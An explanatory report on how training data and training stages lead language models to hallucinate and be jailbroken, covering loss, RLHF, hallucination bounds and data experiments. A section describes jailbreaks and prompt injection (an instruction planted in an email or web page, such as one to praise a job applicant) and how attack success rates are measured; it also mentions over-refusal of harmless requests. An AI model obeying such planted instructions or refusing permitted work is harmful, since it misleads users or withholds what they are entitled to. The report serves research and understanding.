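# Training data and training flaws as causes of hallucination and jailbreaking in large language models

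## What are hallucination and jailbreaking, and how is a language model trained?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on such models. A hallucination is a fluent statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the text supplied to it. A jailbreak is an input that leads a model to comply with a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. Both failures come from training, so explaining them requires some knowledge of what each stage of training rewards.

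### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens, which is why one question can get different answers on different runs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

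P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, to lower a score called the cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, after the text "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, treating each city name as one token. The loss is then −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, if the training text continues with "Canberra", and −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, if it continues with "Sydney".

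Now suppose that nine passages in ten say Canberra and one says Sydney. The model's average loss is then about 0.58. Probabilities of 0.9 for Canberra and 0.1 for Sydney would reduce it to 0.33, the lowest possible value. A model almost certain of the correct answer, with 0.99 for Canberra and 0.01 for Sydney, would have a higher loss of 0.47. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so minimizing it favors true answers only to the extent that the text does.

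Most current models make these predictions with a network design called the transformer, whose central part is attention. The network represents each token as a list of numbers. To update a token's list, attention scores every earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in the earlier tokens' information in proportion to those weights. Many layers repeat this operation, which lets the model connect a pronoun to its noun or answer a question with a figure from a report several pages back. Training determines which tokens receive weight, and because the weights add up to one, increasing one token's weight reduces the weight left for the others.

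### From pretraining to an assistant

In pretraining, the longest stage, developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large corpus of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented one case completely in *Olmo 3* and released the data and intermediate models from every stage. They pretrained their larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 5.5 trillion tokens. In a shorter stage called midtraining, they then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. All training before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

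Late in this process, developers usually extend the context length, the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can receive at once. The developer's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the answer in progress all count towards it. Ettinger and colleagues extended theirs to about 65,000 tokens in a final stage that used less than 2 percent of the training tokens. Long texts are therefore a small part of what a model trains on, and a model that accepts a given length may not handle it well. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), researchers took a model trained at about 8,000 tokens and midtrained it at 256,000. On a benchmark of long-text tasks, it came within about five points of a model trained specifically for long contexts at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but trailed it by 14 points at 256,000.

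Training up to this point produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with loosely related facts, calendar notes and other fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, gave the same name with his dates in office and stopped.

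Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example conversations and train the model to predict the assistant's part of them, using the same loss as in pretraining. Early recipes used about 10,000 examples, according to Lambert, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. The model receives all speakers' turns as one sequence of tokens, with special markers where one turn ends and the next begins.

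Learning from human preferences works on whole answers instead of single tokens. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score, so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. Next, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

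A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimised hard against it can drift into answers that score well and read badly. The objective that Lambert describes therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise (average reward) − β × D_KL(new model ‖ starting model)

D_KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement.

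For some tasks, a program can score the answers. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes typical checks: algebra software for mathematics, unit tests for code, and a pass-or-fail test of whether an answer followed its formatting instructions. No such program exists for chat and long documents, so the same project used a small language model to compare each answer with a reference. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 84.8 percent of 250 examples, so some of the rewards were wrong. Training on automatic rewards has grown quickly. Lambert estimates that post-training took about 5 percent of the total computation for DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model of early 2025, and says the share has risen since.

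Developers usually build refusal training into the other training stages. They include harmful requests paired with refusals in the fine-tuning examples, and in the comparisons they rank refusals of such requests above compliant answers. The same parameters produce both the refusals and every other answer, so it is hard to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Lambert credits RLHF with making models both helpful and harmless, but also treats the refusal of harmless requests as a symptom of too much RLHF.

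### What counts as a hallucination

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses "factuality hallucination" for any false claim, regardless of the input, and "faithfulness hallucination" for any output inconsistent with its source, whether or not the output is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a supplied document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. When asked where the Games took place according to the document, a model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

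Bang and colleagues propose a narrower definition, in which a hallucination must conflict with the input or the training data. They treat a falsehood that agrees with the training data as a different problem. On this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. One practical argument for the distinction is that the remedies differ. A model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer, but only new information will correct an old fact. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition also determines what a benchmark measures. But the narrow definition excludes every falsehood that a model learned accurately from bad data, so adopting it settles in advance part of the question of what bad data cause.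 The broader definition counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination. Both definitions cover fabrication, in which a model invents an answer when its sources contain none. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that describes the stock of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop.

Some researchers dislike the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the production of false details that the speaker does not recognise as false. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that this word is more considerate of people with mental illness, but notes that both terms liken software to a patient. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* limits the likeness to outward behaviour, since a model has no memory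 of lived episodes with gaps to fill.

"Confabulation" also has conflicting technical meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They distinguish such errors from consistent ones learned from false training data. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the word for nearly the opposite case, a confident answer that stays wrong under every rephrasing and sampling setting they try. If the right answer ever appears, they call the error a "semantic illusion", a term that would cover the sotorasib errors. Because usage is unsettled,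 even between two papers that share an author (Yarin Gal), "hallucination" remains the safer general term.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is abstention, not hallucination. Papers often fail to make this distinction. In an audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so. Some published hallucination rates may therefore count "I don't know" as a failure.

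Abstention differs from refusal, which is declining a request because it is judged harmful. The wording of the two can be almost identical, and Bang and colleagues use "refusal" for what this report calls abstention. A model should abstain when asked about an imaginary bookshop and refuse when asked for help with a crime, even if it has the answer. Whether failures of abstention and refusal have a common cause is a separate and harder question.

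### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though the two are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from the user or the developer. The planted instruction may be harmless in itself, such as an instruction to praise a job applicant. Prompt injection works because the model fails to separate instructions from data, which is difficult to do when both arrive in one sequence of tokens. An attack can combine the two methods, but a model that resists one may not resist the other.

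The standard measure of jailbreaking is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this rate depends heavily on how it is measured, including how many tries each request gets. If a request has probability p of succeeding on a single try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98 percent when p is 1 percent and K is 392. They found that a well-known study counted a success for its own method if any of 392 tries worked, but compared the result with a single-try figure for a rival method.

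Another is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(true-positive rate) × α + (false-positive rate) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50 percent of the time and a judge scores each with 80 percent accuracy. The judge overcounts one system's failures and undercounts the other's, so they appear to fail 60 percent and 46 percent of the time. Real discrepancies can be far larger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean success rate of 96.0 percent for one family of attacks when keyword matching decided the outcome, and 2.7 percent when a language model scored the answers against a rubric. Poorly chosen test requests can also make results misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly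 forbidden requests about politics in one published set and judged only one a clear breach of the developer's policy. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore a poor basis for ranking models, but a comparison within one study can still be informative if it uses the same requests and number of tries, and a judge that has been checked on each model.

In a deployed product, a separate filter may block a request before it reaches the model or withhold the model's answer. Hidden instructions may steer the model, and a search tool may supply facts that its parameters lack. A test of the product measures the combined effect, so a low attack success rate may result from the filter, and a low rate of false answers may result from the search tool. Finding out what the model itself learned requires access to the model without these additions, preferably with a record of its training.

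### What it takes to show a cause

Evidence about the causes of hallucination and jailbreaking varies widely in strength. A mathematical proof can show that any model meeting certain conditions must make errors at some minimum rate. The conclusion is certain if those conditions hold, so the remaining question is whether real models and data meet them.

A controlled training run changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* midtrained the same model twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the loss covering only the model's own turns and once with it also covering the output of software tools, and then fine-tuned both versions identically. Including the tool output in the loss lowered the score on a programming benchmark by about 10 points, and little else differed between the runs that could explain the drop. Such runs are expensive, so researchers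 mostly do them on smaller models, and the size of an effect may not carry over to larger ones.

Public checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from successive points in training, offer an approximation that takes less compute. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3 built from the same base model. Some went through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence, and others through reinforcement learning alone. Such comparisons narrow down the stage at which a behaviour appears, but they are weaker evidence of why it appears, because each stage brings new data as well as a new method.

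Researchers can also suppress or amplify part of a trained model's internal activity and observe whether the behaviour changes. A change shows that this activity contributes to the behaviour, but not which data or training stage produced that activity.

The remaining evidence is correlational. For example, a model might make more errors about people whom few web pages mention. The lack of text may cause these errors, but pages about obscure people may also be less accurate, and questions about them may be harder. Only a training run that adds or removes the pages can separate these explanations.

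## Why would a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

A base model trained only on true text would still hallucinate, though errors in training text are another source of false answers. Suppose that a true document gives the birthday of someone who appears nowhere else in the corpus. When the model first reaches the date, its best prediction gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365, for a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. A model that instead gave a probability of 99.9 percent to an admission of ignorance, and divided the rest evenly among the 365 days, would have a loss of about 12.8. Training therefore favours the first model. But if software samples that model's answer to a question about another unfamiliar person's birthday, the result is a specific date that is wrong 364 times in 365.

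### Facts that appear once and facts that never appear

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this kind of reasoning to derive a minimum rate of hallucination. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule lets a model infer from other text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published, 1977, which a model can learn only from text that states it. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules. The result does not require errors on these, because a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can get new comparisons right.

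Kalai and Vempala made the setting as favourable to the model as they could. Every training document is an independent draw from one fixed source and contains at most one fact and no falsehoods, and the model generates statements without a prompt. They also assume that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as they do for reports of who ate what, where and when. Finally, they assume that, given the training data, all statements absent from the data are equally likely to be true, so the model has no basis for choosing among them.

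The result also depends on calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to language models by grouping statements that a model generates with roughly equal probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each group matches the group's share of the source text. They compare whole statements instead of tokens because one fact can have many wordings. Even a useless model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would meet this modest requirement.

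The remaining step is to estimate how much of the source's output is missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a method for problems of this kind, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that each new statement from the source has probability q of stating a particular fact. The fact appears exactly once in n training statements with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. When it does, it adds 1/n to the share of statements whose fact appears only once, so its expected contribution to that share is

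q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

The same fact is missing from the training data with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When it is missing, it adds q to the chance that the source's next statement will be new, so its expected contribution to that chance is

q(1 − q)ⁿ

For a rare fact, the two are almost equal. Summed over all facts, they differ by at most 1/n. The number of facts that appear once, divided by n, is therefore a good estimate of how often the source would state a fact that never appeared. This fraction is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact estimate.

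In its simplest form, their bound holds with probability at least 99 percent for any training method:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods are plentiful and the training set is large. If the singleton rate is 50 percent, about half of what the source produces next will be facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give absent statements a total probability of at least about half. Because the model cannot distinguish the few true ones from the rest, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about people's lunches might be one-offs, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described.

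They also show that the bound is close to the best possible. They construct a nearly calibrated model that memorises every fact in the training data and produces a random new statement only as often as the singleton rate, so it hallucinates no more often than that. All of this model's errors concern facts that never appeared in the training data, rather than facts that appeared once. The singleton rate is used only to estimate how common those unseen facts are.

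### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general bound by comparing text generation with a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid statements. Their test, called "Is-It-Valid", draws half of its items from the training distribution and half uniformly at random from E. Any language model can act as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The bound is

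err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. If A is the set of statements the model accepts, δ is the absolute difference between A's total probability under the model and its total probability under the training distribution.

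The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. The probability that the statement is the test item is only half of 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the model rejects true statements, those statements make up some share of the training text, and a calibrated model must give all the statements it rejects about the same total probability. The true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must go to errors.

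Kalai and colleagues extend the result to prompts. For a prompt c, V_c is the set of valid answers and E_c the set of wrong ones, and the bound becomes

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max_c |V_c| / min_c |E_c| − δ

The middle term now uses the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. The proof does not depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time, so replacing either would not avoid the bound.

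It depends on δ being small, and cross-entropy training tends to make δ small. Suppose the accepted statements make up 40 percent of the training text but the model gives them only 30 percent of its probability, so δ is 0.10. Multiplying the probability of every accepted statement by about 1.56, and then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one, raises their share to 40 percent and lowers the loss by about 0.02. In general, δ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier. If δ is not zero, some adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. This reasoning assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is plausible for a large one.

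The bound is based on classification errors, so it covers causes besides missing facts. Some models cannot represent the distinction they need. A trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from only the previous two, cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of". On an even mix of "She" and "He" prompts, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, probably in part because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the single D.

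### A worked example with birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the general bound into one that depends on the singleton rate. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all in the same format, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate, sr, is then 20 percent. If the other 80 million statements cover 8 million people ten times each, 71 percent of the people have a birthday that appears only once, but sr is still 20 percent because it is a share of statements.

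Now ask the model for birthdays, choosing people as often as the source text mentions them. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 percent of the questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. For these people, validity judgments can do no better than chance on average, so half of them are wrong. This alone makes err_iiv about 10 percent, and doubling it gives an error rate of about 20 percent. The full theorem holds with probability at least 99 percent, where N is the number of training statements:

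err ≥ sr − 2 / min_c |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points. The third term, which allows for chance in the sample, subtracts another 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore be wrong at least 18.0 percent of the time. A companion result shows that some calibrated model is wrong at most 20.1 percent of the time. With only a million statements, the third term would grow to about 12 points and the minimum would fall below 8 percent, although 20 percent would still be the natural estimate.

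The result is very different if each birthday appears many times. Suppose each of the 100 million statements is about a person picked uniformly at random from 10 million people, so that each person is mentioned ten times on average. The chance that a given person is never mentioned is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 percent, and the singleton rate is about the same. The lower bound is then below zero, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. A model that memorised its data could answer almost every question correctly.

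Repeating the original corpus ten times would not have this effect. The singleton rate would drop to zero even though no new birthdays had been added, because the estimate works only when the statements are independent draws. Even adding new text may help less than expected. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a few common items and a long tail of rare ones, the fraction that appears once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

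### Abstention, base models and invented references

A model can avoid every error in the birthday example by answering for people in its training data and abstaining for everyone else. The bound still holds because δ rises to about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate, since the text gives a birthday in the 20 percent of cases where the model abstains. A model that always abstains also makes no errors, but its δ is larger. Both models predict text badly because they assign almost no probability to birthdays that the text goes on to state. Pretraining therefore discourages this solution, and a base model learns to abstain only about as often as its training text does. That is seldom, because text that brings up someone's birthday rarely says the date is unknown.

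For this reason, Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their example is a system that answers questions using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated as a model of language. Post-training can move a model towards this behaviour because post-training does not have to minimise cross-entropy on a corpus. Whether it does so depends on what it rewards. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature* in May 2026, argues that grading answers for accuracy rewards guessing.

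The evidence that real base models are calibrated is indirect. Both papers reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. But the 2023 theorem requires a model to give the right total probability to groups of whole statements, which differs from choosing among four options. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their measure takes too much computation to evaluate for many models.

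Kalai and Vempala's statistical explanation also excludes invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 over a filing that cited cases a chatbot had invented. Published works usually appear in many places, such as indexes, CVs and other works' references, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that nothing statistical forces a model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as another explanation, since even a very large model may not have room for every title along with everything else it must store.

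Real text also violates the simplifying assumptions. If someone eats the same lunch every day, their next lunch is predictable, and a document with several facts may help a model rule out falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala accept that such features could bring the true minimum error rate below their bound. Other violations are likely to raise the error rate, including falsehoods in the corpus and users asking about obscure people more often than the web mentions them. The singleton rate is therefore more useful for identifying which kinds of facts are at risk than for predicting any product's error rate.

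### Tests on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 records listing a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50 percent. It could stay below 100 percent without contradicting the theorem because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the minimum hallucination rate. The slope varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

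They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Lower rates again led to fewer hallucinations. Because the researchers set the rates themselves, this is evidence of a causal effect. The effect may not come from the theorem's mechanism, however, because a sample of fixed size with more repetition also contains fewer distinct facts to memorise.

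Miao and Kearns also changed calibration without altering the original facts. Late in the training of T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28 percent, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by roughly 40 percent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it kept improving in a run without the repetition. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10 percent. GPT-2 is closer in design to current assistants than T5 is, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide. The mixed results are compatible with a lower bound, since miscalibration makes a lower hallucination rate possible but doesn't guarantee one. The published paper lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers, and tests on larger models by researchers with no stake in the theory would add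 more evidence.

If miscalibration can help, perhaps a model could avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is not enough. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Under the 2023 paper's assumptions about sparse and unpredictable facts, nearly all such statements are false, whether or not the model is calibrated. With probability at least 1 − η,

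hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(η|U|))

where K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of statements absent from the training data. If K/|U| is one in a million and η is 1 percent, at least 99.99 percent of the model's new statements are false. A model that spreads its probability over many new statements mostly produces falsehoods, because they are so numerous. One that favours a few has no way to pick the true ones.

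The theorem does not imply that a model must recite its corpus to be truthful, because its assumptions exclude reasoning. A correct sum that appears in no document, for example, falls outside the theorem. Das and Srivastava ran a small test in which bigram-type models generated customer reviews. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of outputs that people and language models judged could not be reviews. But a passage can read like a review and still be false, so the test is only loosely related to hallucination.

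### What "inevitable" means in the other proofs

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion by a different method. They define a hallucination as any failure to match a "ground truth function", which assigns one correct output to every possible input. Their proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in a given class, including each model at every stage of its training, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question is instead defined to differ from the answers of all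 models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

"Inevitable" here means that for any model there is some possible set of correct answers that it fails to match. The proof gives no error rate, and the questions it constructs need not resemble any that people ask. It applies to every computer program that always gives an output, so the result is not specific to language models or their training data. Xu and colleagues note that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their theorem for all computable models does not cover models with access to external knowledge.

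Their paper also covers a more practical limit, which is that some tasks take more computation than a model can perform. For instance, there are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 characters from a two-letter alphabet, and a model with a limited running time could not list them all, however much accurate training data it had. But a model that declined the task would not be hallucinating in the sense used here.

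Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but dispute its practical importance. An infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but almost nobody asks one. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, it comes from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit shown by the diagonal proof.

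Their reply succeeds against the claim that computability explains everyday errors, but "enough" data may be far more than anyone could collect. The theorem assumes nothing about the structure of language, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ inputs of ten tokens. The theorem is also compatible with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which shrinks as fewer facts are missing. This bound is narrower than the diagonal result but more informative, because it links the error rate to a measurable property of the data and shows what a model must give up to avoid those errors.

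A third group of proofs concerns breadth, meaning how much of the valid output a model can cover. An algorithm receives more and more valid strings from an unknown language and must generate new ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that, for any hallucination rate above zero and any coverage up to one half, there are collections of languages for which that rate is the lowest achievable and that coverage is the highest. For these collections, an algorithm cannot reduce errors by accepting less coverage or increase coverage by accepting more errors. The theorem does not show that any natural language belongs to such a collection.

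## Which gaps, errors and biases in training data produce false answers?

Real training data differ from the true, independent statements that the proofs assume. They mention most facts rarely, contain false claims, and repeat some associations far more often than others. Fine-tuning data can also state facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Researchers have run experiments on all four faults, but only some of those experiments changed the training data, so the evidence that these faults cause false answers is uneven.

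### Rare facts, missing facts and knowledge cutoffs

Most facts belong to a "long tail" of facts that each appear in few documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model with public training data, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. The counts were rough, because only a third of 300 manually checked documents contained enough information to answer the question.

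Questions about rare facts might be inherently harder, so the researchers also changed the data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a corpus of web text, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents. It changed little on those with few, because the first model already did badly on them. The second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse overall.

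Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well. More recent results suggest that storage is no longer the main obstacle, at least for facts on Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the fact. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to name the band that played its first gig at that club.

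GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without a reasoning step. With reasoning, the models tested recalled 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. The leading models encoded popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two groups often differed by more than 25 points. Rarity therefore seems to impair recall as well as storage. A model can give false answers about facts that its corpus contains, and the singleton rate does not account for these errors. However, developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, so facts that appear only on an obscure web page may still be missing.

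Invented concepts can test how models answer when their training data contains nothing about a subject. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real names. They kept only names with no exact match in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. Any description of such a concept is a fabrication, so they counted every answer except an abstention as a hallucination. The models they tested hallucinated more often when a question took the concept's existence for granted. Six widely used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer commercial model, with rates of 6.3 and 41.6 percent on a smaller set of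 invented technical terms.

Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts, both rare ones (at most 15 appearances in the corpus) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those for common ones. This supports using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones. But correlated rates can still differ in size, and the study did not vary how often any model saw a concept in training.

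A model's training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so they lack later facts. The corpus often contains an older answer in many documents, so the model repeats something that used to be true, such as naming Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. A larger model trained on the same data would make the same mistake. Facts from the last months before the cutoff are probably poorly covered too, because people had little time to write about them. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) groups failures on time-dependent knowledge with those on rare, specialist and cultural knowledge, and concludes that all of them remain poorly characterised.

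### False claims in the training text

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, so it also rewards reproducing common errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these errors "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that have a high probability in the training text. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and each is one that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access.

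Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on trivia questions with the same form but no misconception, so the form was probably not the problem. The scores were low partly because Lin and colleagues tried many of the questions on GPT-3 first and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. They tested existing models without changing the training text, so their explanation remained an inference.

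Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on false Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up less than 2 percent of the training tokens. The false posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu then gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

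Over three training runs, models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, and these accounted for 13 of the 15 false answers. The conditions were otherwise matched, so the difference is good evidence that the false posts caused the increase. The size of the effect is less certain, because the three runs on the false posts gave 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12. The misleading wording mattered more than the number in the posts, since training on it produced claims of arson arrests even when the text gave the correct figure of 24.

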